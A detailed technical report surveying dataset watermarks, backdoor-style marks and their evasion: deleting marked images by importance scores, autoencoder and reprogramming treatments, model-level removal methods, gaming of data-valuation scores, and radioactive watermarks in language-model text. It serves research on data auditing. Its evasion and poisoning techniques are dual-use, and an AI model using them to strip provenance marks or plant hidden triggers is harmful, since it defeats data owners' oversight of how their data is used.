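The method picks images that make the mark harder to detect, so these marked images were not a random sample. That may make the comparison more apt, since the marked images that a search misses are also the ones that looked least out of place. The choice of images seems to change the success rate by only a few points. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) tried a different way of choosing them with 1.5% of CIFAR-10 marked. Compared with random choice, it raised the success rate by an average of 3 points for a patch and 5.5 points for a blended picture. The results at 1.5% and 2% were similar to those at 1%, so there seems to be no sharp change around 1.25%.

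The results for faces are similar. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) disguised marked photographs so that their labels looked correct. The success rate was still 95.4% after the number of marked photographs was cut from 59 to 30, out of 4,921.

Other marks need far more examples. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that a wave-like pattern worked extremely well with 2% of the data marked, while random squares were only moderately successful even when an impractically large share was marked. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two clean-label attacks succeeded only 48.18% and 1.78% of the time when they marked a tenth of the chosen class, which would be 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes. It also describes the BadNets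 patch and a blended picture as weak when 1% of the data is marked, which is hard to reconcile with the 98.4% above. In a similarly delicate case, Just and colleagues blended a picture of one cat into 50 correctly labelled frog photographs so that the model would call that cat a frog. Deleting examples according to their scores brought the model's confidence in the wrong answer below 40%.

The earlier deletions that largely got rid of a visible pattern left far fewer marks. After Hammoudeh and Lowd's deletion, about 19 patterned photographs remained in a set of 10,000, or 0.2%. Li, Li and colleagues left four or five patched images in CIFAR-10. The patterns and models differed, so these results don't set a general limit, but they suggest that a trainer must reduce the number of simple marks to a couple of dozen or fewer, far below 500. Even to get down to 40 marks among 40,000 images, the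 trainer in the worked example would have to find 2,460 of the 2,500, or 98.4%.

Just and colleagues show the results of retraining only as curves. With most of the scores they compared with *LAVA*, they had to delete more than 13,000 images, over a quarter of the dataset, before the planted response began to weaken.

The trainer could delete more, because losing ordinary images lowers accuracy surprisingly little. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on parts of CIFAR-10. With 80% of the images (40,000, as in the worked example), accuracy was 93.01%, compared with 93.2% to 93.6% for their marked models trained on everything. Accuracy was 91.45% with half the images and 87.40% with a fifth. A search that deletes mostly unusual images might lower accuracy more than this, since unusual images can be the only examples of their kind.

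The arithmetic is different for an instance-based mark, because the model has to memorise each picture separately. Suppose an owner planted 100 abstract pictures and the trainer deleted 80. The model should still give the planted answer for the other 20, and for about 6 of the deleted ones by chance, if it matches as often as the unmarked models of Adi and colleagues did. A success rate of 26% would fail their test, which requires nearly all answers to match. But if an unmarked model matched 10% of the time, it would match 26 or more out of 100 less than once in 100,000 tries. An owner who compares the result with chance could therefore still make a case after losing four fifths of the marks.

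### Treating the images, the training or the answers

A trainer can try to hide the use of a dataset without finding the marked examples. *DATABench* tests 17 such methods, which Shao and colleagues call evasion attacks, against nine auditing methods. Six of the attacks act before training, four during it and seven afterwards. Five of the auditing methods rely on planted marks, and the other four don't need them.

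DVBW, the method of Li, Zhu and colleagues from the start of this report, is the best known of the planted marks. Here it blends the same faint pattern into each marked image. UBW-P also uses a shared pattern but gives the marked images random wrong labels, and the owner checks whether the pattern causes the model to make any kind of error. UBW-C does the same but keeps the labels correct. ZeroMark checks for a pattern without revealing it, and the domain watermark teaches the model to classify some unusually hard images correctly.

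The table shows how often CIFAR-10 models gave the planted response after three of the treatments. A denoising autoencoder is a network that compresses and rebuilds each training image, which tends to remove faint patterns. Adversarial training adds images altered to fool the model, so that it becomes less sensitive to small changes. Reprogramming leaves the trained model unchanged and puts a second network in front of it to transform each input.

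| Mark | Unmarked model | No treatment | Autoencoder | Adversarial training | Reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVBW | 10.0% | 100% | 16.4% | 100% | 9.5% |
| UBW-P | 11.7% | 87.2% | 31.2% | 76.8% | 25.6% |
| UBW-C | 11.7% | 75.5% | 72.3% | 28.2% | 76.4% |
| ZeroMark | 10.0% | 100% | 19.0% | 100% | 10.7% |
| Domain watermark | 11.7% | 67.2% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The autoencoder nearly erased DVBW while lowering accuracy only from 86.6% to 83.4%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy slightly more and had no effect on DVBW, although it nearly destroyed the domain watermark. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the planted signal. DVBW and UBW-P change labels, which pushes the model to learn the pattern more strongly than the subtler marks do. But a search by importance scores also finds wrong labels most easily, so an owner has to choose between a stronger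 signal and marked examples that are harder to find.

DVBW did much better on larger photographs. Shao and colleagues trained a transformer, a different type of network, on 100 classes of ImageNet. After the autoencoder treatment, the mark still had a success rate of 91.3%, while the model's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.3%. The images, the number of classes and the type of network all changed, so it's unclear which of them preserved the mark. Pretraining on ImageNet doesn't explain it, because a pretrained model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 lost the mark almost as completely, with a success rate of 20.0%. Shao and colleagues conclude that auditing methods remain vulnerable with modern models and large datasets. This is fair for the methods as a group, some of which failed on ImageNet without any treatment, but it doesn't hold for DVBW and the autoencoder.

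Two seemingly drastic treatments failed to remove the DVBW watermark on CIFAR-10. Differentially private training left the watermark's success rate at 100% and reduced accuracy by more than 20 points. It limits the effect of any single example, but the model learns the watermark from many examples with the same pattern. Training on synthetic images from a generator fitted to the marked dataset left the success rate at 99.96%, presumably because the generator had learned to reproduce the pattern.

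### When the test fails but the mark is still there

A watermark can still have a high success rate when its official test no longer detects it. After randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input, DVBW's success rate was still 100%, but its p-value was 1.00, so the test found nothing. ZeroMark's test failed in the same way after adversarial training, and so did UBW-C's after reprogramming, with a success rate of 76.4%. A trainer who gets this result is still exposed to a simpler test, in which the owner checks the model's labels for the planted answer.

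Ordinary model errors can also be mistaken for a surviving watermark. For UBW-P, the owner counts any wrong answer as a success, so the success rate rises whenever a treatment makes the model worse. After a wavelet filter smoothed fine detail out of the training images, the success rate was 29.0%, above the 25% limit. But the model's accuracy had dropped to 74.4%, so it was also wrong on 25.6% of plain images. Ordinary errors therefore accounted for nearly all of the apparent watermark, which is consistent with the p-value of 1.00.

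A treatment can also hide the mark by rejecting the inputs used to test for it. One outlier detector, which rejects inputs that look unusual, reduced DVBW's success rate to 1.8% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Another detector, based on nearest neighbours, accepted almost all the test images, leaving the rate at 99.6%. Anyone with a copy of the model could still test it without the detector.

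### How much accuracy a treatment may cost

*DATABench* counts a treatment as failed when accuracy drops by more than 10%, because a trainer gains nothing from removing a mark if the model becomes useless. By that rule, the wavelet filter failed against all nine auditing methods, although Shao and colleagues write that it evades seven of them. Their table shows accuracy falling by more than 10 points in every case, from 10.5 for UBW-C (83.05% to 72.51%) to 15.5 for ZeroMark (87.14% to 71.66%). The relative losses are larger still, so the filter also fails if the 10% is read as a relative loss.

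The rule also affects a few other claims. Reprogramming defeats six methods instead of eight, because it lowered accuracy by more than 11 points with UBW-P and almost 24 with the domain watermark. Synthetic data defeats three instead of four. All five successes claimed for the autoencoder still count, with accuracy losses between 1.7 and 3.3 points. Shao and colleagues used standard settings throughout, and they note that tuning could often reduce the loss of accuracy, though it might also weaken removal. A gentler wavelet filter might therefore pass the rule, but they don't report testing one.

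Even a treatment that passes is hardly worth using if it loses nearly 10 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, discarding four fifths of CIFAR-10 led to a loss of only about 6 points. Several treatments, including the autoencoder and reprogramming, also require clean images of the same kind, and the trainer in *DATABench* has 7,500 of them. The trainer should therefore compare the treated model with one trained only on those images. If the second model is nearly as good, using the owner's dataset helped little.

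Computing time matters less, except for producing the synthetic dataset, which took about 65 times as long as ordinary training. Treatments applied during training made it take 1.5 to 13.6 times as long, and those applied afterwards added almost no time.

### A filter that left the mark in place

The closest published counterpart to deletion by importance scores is a test of Meta-Sift, a method that removes suspicious examples before training. Zhu, Liang and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 with a BadNets mark. The mark's success rate fell only from 100% to 99.70%, while accuracy fell from 94.44% to 88.68%. Going by Chen and colleagues' figures, discarding most of the dataset would cause an accuracy loss of about that size. Even so, enough marked images remained for the model to learn the response in full. Meta-Sift did somewhat better against the Narcissus mark, reducing the success rate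 from 87.34% to 49.40%, still well above the 30% limit.

The low-rate results suggest a possible reason the filter did worse on the cruder mark. A model needs very few examples to learn a bold patch, so deleting only some of the marked images would achieve nothing, while every deletion would weaken a subtle mark a little. This is a guess, because Zhu, Liang and colleagues don't report how many marked images the filter found.

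Treatments of the finished model had the reverse pattern. Two, NAD and BCU, cut the BadNets mark to 3.11% and 1.56% but left Narcissus at 75.41% and 61.72%. Only one of the nine existing methods in the comparison brought Narcissus below 30%, and the treated model was about 9 points less accurate than the untreated one. Zhu, Liang and colleagues' own procedure, which retrains through a second model, defeated all eleven verification methods they tested on CIFAR-10 and on a smaller version of ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by roughly one to three points.

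### Removing marks from a finished model

Early work on removal studied how a thief who has only a finished model could make it forget its marks. Adi and colleagues had found that their marks survived further training on clean data. Chen and colleagues showed that the marks survived because this training barely changed the model. Larger changes removed the marks but also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, especially when the thief had little data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.9% when the thief had a fifth of the training set. Adding pictures from other collections, labelled by the stolen model, brought it back to about 72%. Training a new model on the same fifth gave only 56.7%, so the thief still benefited from stealing the model.

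Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, retested an early version of *REFIT* and found it much less effective than Chen and colleagues had. They used a different training algorithm, which may partly explain the difference. With a fifth of CIFAR-10, REFIT left a mark made of unrelated images at 100%, 35% or 22%, depending on the training settings. Their own method, WILD, covers random parts of clean images with noise and trains the model to treat both versions alike. With a fifth of the data, it brought every mark they tried below 20%, and the mark made of unrelated images was the hardest to remove.

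WILD also had one failure, on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the data, where the stamped pattern still worked 97.42% of the time against one version of it. That version kept an accuracy of 90.31%, higher than any other version or competitor in the test, so anyone who measured only accuracy would have picked it as the best result.

In *Neural Dehydration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the need for data much further. Their method uses the model's parameters to reconstruct images resembling the marked ones, then trains the model not to respond to them. It removed all ten kinds of mark they tested with less than 2% of the training data, and five of the ten with no data. They report that the models kept at least 90% of their original performance, so a model that started at 93% accuracy could fall to about 84%.

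The next table compares what each approach requires. The figures are for pattern-based marks on CIFAR-10, except those in the last row, which cover ten kinds of mark and three datasets. The models started from different accuracies, so the changes in accuracy are more informative than the accuracies themselves.

| Route | Access | Clean data | Accuracy | Mark afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by *LAVA* scores | Dataset and training | 10,000 images | No figure | Up to 500 of 2,500 marked images left |
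| Autoencoder | Dataset and training | 7,500 images | 86.6% to 83.4% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training | Dataset and training | None | 86.6% to 82.3% | 100% |
| Reprogramming | Finished model | 7,500 images | 86.6% to 83.5% | 9.5% |
| *REFIT* | Model parameters | 10,000 images | 93.2% to 92.1% | Below 20% |
| WILD | Model parameters | 10,000 images | 91.3% to 89.4% | 6.6% |
| *Neural Dehydration* | Model parameters | Under 2% of training set, or none | At least 90% of original | Removed |

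Methods applied to a finished model seem to need fewer resources than the others, but their developers tested them mainly on marks that a model's builder had planted. These methods also need either clean data or a way to recover the mark from the parameters. A trainer has the parameters too and could use the same methods. But if the trainer's only data is the owner's dataset, further training on it would teach the model the marks again.

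## Marks that look like useful data, and scores that can be manipulated

An owner who expects a trainer to search for marks with importance scores can try to make the marked examples score as well as the others. Under the KNN-Shapley formula, one way is to give them correct labels. The stamped frog discussed earlier was the 20th nearest example to a validation photograph of a frog, with 980 correctly labelled frogs farther away. With the label "dog", it scored −0.049. With the label "frog", it would score 1/20 − (1/20 − 1/1,000), or 0.001, the same as the unmarked frogs around it. The i-th nearest example always scores 1/i higher with a correct label than with a wrong one. The stamped pattern affects the score only if it moves the image in feature space.

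A clean-label mark that barely changes an image's features should therefore escape a ranking by KNN-Shapley. This is an inference from the formula, and at least one test of a similar score suggests otherwise. When Just and colleagues blended a cat into 50 correctly labelled frog photographs, deleting images by score weakened the planted response. A correct label also gives limited protection against tracing from a suspicious output. Hammoudeh and Lowd used such tracing to find 65.1% of the correctly labelled photographs in one of their attacks.

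### Fewer marks and less regular answers

In *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the wrong labels but use very few. Their watermark, DIP, is meant for people who sell data through a broker. A dishonest broker may resell the data without telling the sellers, to avoid paying their share, and may filter it first. DIP marks 1% of the examples and plants a less regular response than usual.

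One version works with models that return only a label. The data's owner adds a pattern to the chosen images, then relabels 20% of them as one class and 80% as another. A model trained on them outputs the two labels in roughly that ratio for images with the pattern. The owner runs two tests, one for whether nearly all the outputs are either of the two labels and one for whether the labels appear in the planted ratio, and uses the smaller p-value. Without a correction, this could raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 10%, although the p-values for unmarked models were all 1.

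The other version needs the model's confidence in every class. The dataset contains each stamped image four times, once with a chosen wrong label and three times with the right one. The model still answers correctly but ranks the chosen label second.

On CIFAR-10, the label version with a small white patch had a success rate of 99.6%. Across all the patterns tested, accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points. A subtle warping of the image failed, with a success rate of 22.3% and a p-value of 0.27, because the model couldn't learn it from so few examples. A mark that is rare and faint may be hard to find, but may also have no effect.

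Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that DIP still works with 0.4% of the data marked, and that the other watermarks they tried fail below 1% when the model returns only labels. The second claim depends on a very strict test. For example, they count DVBW as having failed when the developer rotated the training images, although the model still gave the planted answer 94% of the time. An unmarked model would give it at most about 10% of the time, so an owner could make a strong case by comparing the two rates.

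The three data-cleaning methods tested were SCAn, Beatrix and ASSET. SCAn checks whether the images in a class seem to come from two different groups, and Beatrix looks for classes with unusual patterns of activity inside the model. Both test whether a dataset contains marks, while ASSET ranks individual examples. It uses 1,000 clean images to train a model that exaggerates the difference in loss between marked and ordinary data. In the table, CBW is a clean-label mark with a single planted answer.

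| Watermark | Datasets flagged by SCAn | Datasets flagged by Beatrix | AUROC of ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVBW | 58% | 6% | 0.87 |
| CBW | 39% | 4% | 0.76 |
| Domain watermark | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| DIP, label version | 4% | 0% | 0.59 |
| DIP, confidence version | 0% | 0% | 0.38 |

A correct label isn't enough to hide a mark, since ASSET found CBW's marks nearly as well as DVBW's. Beatrix did poorly against every watermark, so its failure against DIP is only weak evidence that DIP's marks are especially hard to find. ASSET's AUROC of 0.38 means that it tended to rank marked images as less suspicious than clean ones. A trainer could raise the AUROC to 0.62 by reversing the ranking, but would have no obvious reason to do so.

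After cleaning with ASSET, marked images still made up 0.41% of the data in the label version, just enough for verification. DIP also withstood three training procedures meant to suppress planted responses and one meant to protect privacy, with success rates between 72.9% and 95.9%.

None of these tests used importance scores, and DIP has no obvious protection against them. A stamped frog labelled "dog" gets the same KNN-Shapley score whether the other stamped images are labelled "dog" or "ship". If a trainer deleted a fifth of the data and that removed more than 68% of the marks, the marked share would fall from 1% to below 0.4%. The search in *LAVA* found at least 80% of its marks within the same fraction of the data, though it had 10,000 clean images to help. A search for near-identical images with conflicting labels might also expose the confidence version.

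### When the broker and the developer work together

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also consider a broker who conspires with the developer. In one test, the broker told the developer which labels DIP used, and the developer trained the model to resist small image changes in those classes. The success rate was still 94.9%. In another, the broker cleaned the data with ASSET and the developer used CBD, a training method that tries to separate planted links from real ones. The success rate was 90.2%. The label version with a blended pattern was the weakest here, but the model's accuracy also fell sharply.

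Two further defences acted on the finished model. MM-BD, which checks for signs of a planted response, detected none of 20 marked models. TED, which is meant to detect the owner's test inputs, caught 22.5% of 1,000 while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary inputs. If a developer refused the flagged queries, about 77 out of every 100 of the owner's queries would still get through, and the label version of DIP needs only about 40.

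The published figures therefore include no collusion attack that removed the mark. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in their conference slides that "strong attacks are effective", but they give no figures there to explain this. A colluding pair could also score the data against clean images before training, but the researchers did not try this attack.

### Correct labels on medical scans

*X-Mark* uses correctly labelled chest X-rays. A fixed pattern can disappear when a developer shrinks a large scan for training, so a generator network makes a different faint change to each scan, mainly in the chest area. A penalty on fine detail helps the changes survive shrinking. The researchers tested the method on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays, marking scans labelled "No Finding" at a rate of 10%. The resulting model gave this label to every marked test scan whose correct label was different.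 The mark still worked when they shrank the scans to 128 × 128 pixels, but weakened at 64 × 64.

These marks may not escape an importance score because of how they trained the generator. They trained it to make an ordinary, unmarked classifier read a marked scan with no finding as abnormal, and a marked abnormal scan as normal. Making normal scans look abnormal encourages a new model to learn the mark, since the rest of the image no longer points clearly to the right label. But it also makes the marked training scans look mislabelled to a network, even though a radiologist would accept their labels. If the trainer's features come from a similar network, KNN-Shapley may give these scans low scores. A very different network might still place them among the other normal scans.

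The second aim creates a risk of false accusations. Adding the mark raised the probability of "No Finding" by 0.84 on average in the marked model, but also by 0.26 in an unmarked one. The researchers suggest that the mark resembles features a classifier learns anyway. A simpler explanation is that the generator learned to raise this probability in an unmarked classifier.

The unmarked model passed the test, with a p-value of 0.41, only because the researchers required a rise of more than 0.25. Li, Zhu and colleagues used a margin of 0.2. With that margin, the p-value would have been about 0.02, judging from the researchers' figures, and the owner would have accused an innocent developer.

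The researchers tried two ways of removing the mark from the finished model, neither of which involved deleting training examples. The success rate barely changed when they retrained the model's final layers on unmarked scans for up to 100 rounds, or when they pruned it. These results are hard to interpret because the paper gives no success rate for an unmarked model. If unmarked models often give the planted answer too, a high rate after pruning doesn't show that the mark survived.

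### A mark in every row

A ranking can't separate marked examples from unmarked ones if every example carries part of the mark. Che, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *RaMark*, use this idea for tables of synthetic data, which hospitals and banks can release instead of confidential records. The owner chooses two secret directions in the space of numerical columns, so that each row has a coordinate u along one and v along the other. A diffusion model generates the rows in many small steps, and at each step the method nudges them towards the curve

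v = sin(2πωu)

where ω is a secret frequency. To test a suspicious table, the owner groups the rows by u, averages v within each group, and checks whether a wave of frequency ω is stronger than chance would explain.

The main threat is someone who trains a new generator on the marked table and publishes its output as their own. No original row survives, so marks attached to particular rows disappear. A generator that reproduces the relationships between columns should also reproduce the wave. Che and colleagues prove that the strength of the wave in the two tables differs by ε or more with a probability of at most

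4 · exp(−ℓε²/C₁) + C₂ · W/ε

where ℓ is the number of groups, W the distance between the distributions of the two sets of averages, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the signal. A second theorem limits W when the distributions of the tables themselves are close.

The paper argues from this that nobody can remove the mark without making the data less useful. The theorems don't quite establish that, because they assume the two tables are similar, not just that both are useful. For example, a table could remain good for predicting house prices while losing relationships that don't affect the price. But someone who doesn't know the secret directions would have trouble working out which relationships to disturb.

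The experiments used one table from particle physics and one of house prices, with 50 marked and 50 unmarked versions of each. For every version, the researchers checked 100,000 possible keys, as a service with that many customers would have to do, and kept the highest score. After retraining with four kinds of generator, the AUROC for telling marked tables from unmarked ones was between 0.79 and 1.00. None of seven earlier methods exceeded 0.60. The generator with the lowest results also damaged the data most, reducing the F1 score, a measure of prediction quality, from 0.70 to about 0.6 on the physics table.

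Che and colleagues also added noise, deleted or inserted rows at random, and deleted up to half of the columns. RaMark had the best or nearly the best results throughout. They did not test deleting rows by importance score, but RaMark leaves no unmarked rows for such a search to keep.

The method applies in fewer cases than the other marks. The owner must generate the data, at least two columns must contain continuous numbers, and the test requires the suspicious table itself. The test doesn't show whether a classifier that answers queries was trained on the table.

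### Noise in the validation data

One weakness of the trainer's scores is that they depend on the validation data. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of validation examples and left the training data unchanged. They calculated KNN-Shapley scores with K = 5 on one artificial dataset and six real ones, including speech, text and credit records. As the noise increased, the scores moved towards zero and fewer of them were positive.

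Noise changes which training examples are nearest to a validation example. When the validation example is near the boundary between two classes, its neighbours become a mix of examples with right and wrong labels, so their contributions partly cancel. Far from the boundary, the prediction stays the same but the credit shifts between neighbours. When Shen and colleagues averaged the scores from two such validation examples in different classes, noise reduced the number of training examples with positive scores by around 700.

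The stamped frog shows why this could hide a mark. As the 20th nearest example, it scored 0.05 less than a correctly labelled image at the same rank. If noise made it the 500th, the difference would be only 0.002. A trainer who deletes everything with a negative score would also lose more good data, because more ordinary examples would fall below zero. But if all the scores shrank in proportion, their order would stay the same, and a trainer who deletes the lowest tenth would delete the same examples. Shen and colleagues measured the spread of the scores and the number above zero, but not how well the ranking finds bad examples.

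The proposed correction stretches the scores back to their original spread, separately for validation examples near the boundary and far from it. It then shifts the scores until the original share of them is positive. Both steps use the scores from the clean validation data, so a trainer who already has those scores doesn't need the correction. Without them, the trainer would have to guess the original spread.

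### Reasonable choices that change the ranking

Even with clean data, a trainer has to decide how to measure performance and what to do with subsets too small to train on. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, examine how much such choices affect a family of scores that includes leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values. They varied three choices, one at a time. The first was the minimum size of a trainable subset, which they set as high as a tenth of the dataset. Any smaller subset was given the performance of an untrained model. The second was whether to use mean squared error or its square root. The third was how heavily to weigh false positives against false negatives.

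These choices don't affect the model trained on the full dataset, but they can move individual examples far up or down the ranking. The largest reported changes came from how small subsets were treated. On a dataset about credit, this choice alone could change the Shapley payment for a typical example by about five times the average payment, and for some examples by up to 15 times. In all the datasets, one choice could determine whether 2% to 5% of the examples were kept or deleted by a rule that removes the lowest-ranked tenth. That is equal to between a fifth and a half of the number of examples the rule deletes.

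Banzhaf rankings depended much less than Shapley rankings on how small subsets were treated, because such subsets carry little weight in the Banzhaf average. The two rankings were about equally sensitive to the other two choices. Leave-one-out ignores small subsets, and its ranking stays the same if someone replaces the average squared error with its square root.

A dishonest valuer who has already trained models on many subsets could exploit this freedom by recalculating the scores under several plausible definitions and publishing the scores that most favour a chosen group. For small subsets, the valuer can pick the most favourable treatment for each size separately. A group's total score changes linearly with the relative weight given to false positives and false negatives, so the most favourable weight is always at one end of the permitted range. An auditor could guard against this manipulation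 by fixing the definition before seeing any scores.

Diehl and Wilson leave KNN-Shapley out of their analysis of manipulation because it has an exact formula. KNN-Shapley still involves choices, such as K, the features and how to treat missing votes.

### Contributors who raise their own scores

Contributors can also manipulate their scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who pays for data according to its influence. For each validation example, contributors receive a fixed payment for the 100 most influential training examples. A dishonest contributor who supplies 0.1% to 3.5% of the data makes small changes to real examples and keeps their labels.

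The first method, the Shadow Attack, assumes that the contributor can obtain similar data and knows how the developer trains. The contributor trains several imitation models and adjusts the examples until their gradients align with those of likely validation examples. The second, the Outlier Attack, requires only answers from an earlier version of the developer's model. The contributor alters each example until the model assigns a lower probability to the correct label. This makes the example's gradient larger, so influence methods tend to estimate a larger effect for it.

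| Data, model and score | Share before | After Shadow Attack | After Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression, influence function | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| MNIST, convolutional network, TRAK | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRAK | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% |
| Shakespeare text, small language model, TRAK | 0.35% | Not tested | 0.92% |

TRAK is a faster method related to influence functions that uses compressed gradients. In a test on a small set of handwritten digits, both attacks also worked against Shapley values estimated by retraining. The Shadow Attack raised the contributor's share from 1.52% to 4.35%, and the Outlier Attack raised it from 1.12% to 2.18%. Random changes of the same size had little effect. The headline range of 185% to 643% for the Outlier Attack is the new share as a percentage of the old one, so the smallest gain was 85%.

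An owner could presumably use the same methods to raise marked examples from the bottom of an influence ranking. Wang, Deng and colleagues didn't try this or attack KNN-Shapley. The Outlier Attack might even lower an image's KNN-Shapley value, since an image altered to look less like its class could end up among neighbours with other labels. A trainer who compared both kinds of score might then notice examples with high influence and low KNN-Shapley values.

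In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates to a central server, so the server can't inspect the examples. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant can exploit this to claim more credit. The participant trains on its real data together with a small batch of synthetic examples from classes it lacks. In each round, it adjusts the synthetic examples so that their gradient has about the same direction and size as the latest change in the shared model. It also constrains them to stay useful for the ordinary task.

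The update therefore looks normal and helpful. In experiments with several datasets, models and scoring methods, the participant's score rose while the accuracy of the shared model stayed about the same. Most honest participants lost part of their share. The steady accuracy suggests that the extra credit was largely undeserved, although supplying missing classes could in principle be a real contribution. A server that removed the lowest-scoring participants would keep this participant and might exclude an honest one.

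### Bounds, splitting and proofs

One response is to calculate how far a score could move. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) replace a single influence estimate with an interval:

estimate ± ε · L

Here ε is the largest shift in the training data that the guarantee covers, and L is the fastest rate at which the estimate can change as the data shifts. If the intervals for two examples don't overlap, no shift of size ε or smaller can reverse their order.

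For deep networks, L is enormous when distance is measured in the ordinary way. Influence estimates give great weight to directions in feature space along which the data hardly varies, so a tiny step in one of them can change the estimate completely. Using ordinary distance, Li, Li and Chen couldn't guarantee the order of a single pair. They then measured distance relative to how much the data varies in each direction, so that a small step counts as a long one where the data varies little. This let them guarantee the order of 68.7% of pairs for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10.

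The improvement comes partly from excluding the most damaging shifts. A dishonest contributor has no reason to avoid rare directions, and the Outlier Attack may well depend on them. The guarantee also treats the trained network as fixed, so it doesn't cover changes that lead training to a different solution.

Contributors can also gain by splitting their data between accounts. Suppose two contributors each hold enough data to train a perfect model alone. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If one splits its data between two accounts, and each part is still sufficient, each of the three accounts gets a third of the credit, so that contributor receives two thirds. A valuer can prevent this by scoring individual examples and paying each contributor the sum, because an example's score then doesn't depend on which account it came from. But a contributor could still gain by submitting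 copies, because each copy counts as another example. With leave-one-out, an exact copy can instead reduce a useful example's score to zero.

ZK-Value addresses a different kind of dishonesty, in which a valuer reports scores that don't follow from the stated method. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. This could help an auditor who can't publish the dataset. But the proof shows only that the valuer computed the scores as stated. It could still be valid if the validation data were noisy, the definition of performance were self-serving, or a contributor had altered the examples.

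### Where to place the marks

How well a mark works may depend on how valuable the example was before marking. Highly valued examples seem more exposed to some attacks, including membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training set. This can help data owners, because auditing methods that don't plant signals look for much the same evidence. A trainer would also lose more accuracy by deleting valuable examples. Both points favour putting clean-label marks on valuable examples, as long as the marks barely change their features.

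However, very influential examples can attract attention. Li, Li and Chen ranked training examples by self-influence, a measure of how strongly an example affects the model's own prediction for it. When they gave some examples wrong labels, 94.1% of those examples appeared in the top 20% of the ranking. They didn't test watermarks, but a mark that makes a correctly labelled example unusual might also move it up the ranking.

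The KNN-Shapley formula suggests that marks with wrong labels are harder to find when they are placed on less valuable examples. A wrong label lowers the score of the i-th nearest example to a validation image by 1/i, so the fifth nearest loses 0.2 and the 500th only 0.002. An image that closely resembles many validation images would be valuable with its correct label, but would fall to the bottom of the ranking with a wrong one. DIP chooses images near the centres of clusters, which helps the model learn the planted ratio. These images are probably close to many validation images, so KNN-Shapley may find them more easily than images chosen at random.

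## Watermarks in the training data of language and image generators

A watermark in generated text usually runs through the whole text, like the wave that RaMark puts into every row of a table, so a trainer can't remove it by deleting a few suspicious examples. Such watermarks can also be radioactive, meaning that a company that watermarks its language model's answers may be able to tell when somebody has trained another model on them.

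People who own human-written text can use the same technique if they first have a language model rephrase it with a watermark. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) found that this works well on books and Wikipedia articles, but less well on computer code, where the wording can't change much without breaking the program.

### From a secret key to a trained model

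A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark changes how the program picks. In the best-known design, the program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, then adds a fixed amount δ to the model's raw score for every green token. The division looks random to anyone without the key.

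Suppose "quick" and "fast" are equally likely to come next, and only "quick" is green. With δ = 2, the odds in favour of "quick" rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 50% to 88%. The watermark is weaker in predictable text, because it changes the probabilities very little when the model is already almost certain of the next word.

Other designs leave the probabilities unchanged on average. In Gumbel-max sampling, the key and the preceding tokens give each token v a number R between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the highest value of

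R^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. If "quick" has a probability of 0.7 and an R of 0.5, its value is 0.37. If "fast" has a probability of 0.3 and an R of 0.9, its value is 0.70, so "fast" wins. Over all possible keys, "quick" would still win 70% of the time. But the winners tend to have high numbers, which somebody with the key can check. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, holds a knockout tournament between candidate tokens, with the key deciding the winners.

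A model trained on watermarked text learns these preferences along with the content, because the key always favours the same continuations after the same few tokens. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's predictions after the word "the" in 1,000 passages. Training on unmarked answers changed the predictions differently from passage to passage, but the watermark shifted them in much the same way every time.

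The bias is harder to learn when the watermark depends on more preceding tokens, because each combination of tokens occurs less often. Pan and colleagues had one language model write 200,000 watermarked questions and answers and trained Llama-7B on them. They then tested Llama-7B's writing for the watermark in batches of a million tokens. The table gives the typical p-value.

| Preceding tokens used | Green list | SynthID-Text |
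|---|---|---|
| None | About 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁸ | About 10⁻⁴⁰²⁷ |
| One | About 10⁻²⁵³⁶ | About 10⁻⁸⁸⁶ |
| Two | 1.7 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| Three | 0.14 | 0.64 |

### The test and its false alarms

To test a suspect model for a green-list watermark, the owner counts how many of its tokens are green. If the model never trained on the marked text, each token should be green with a known probability γ, often one half. The p-value is the chance of getting at least G green tokens out of N:

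p = Σ from k = G to N of C(N, k) · γᵏ · (1 − γ)^(N − k)

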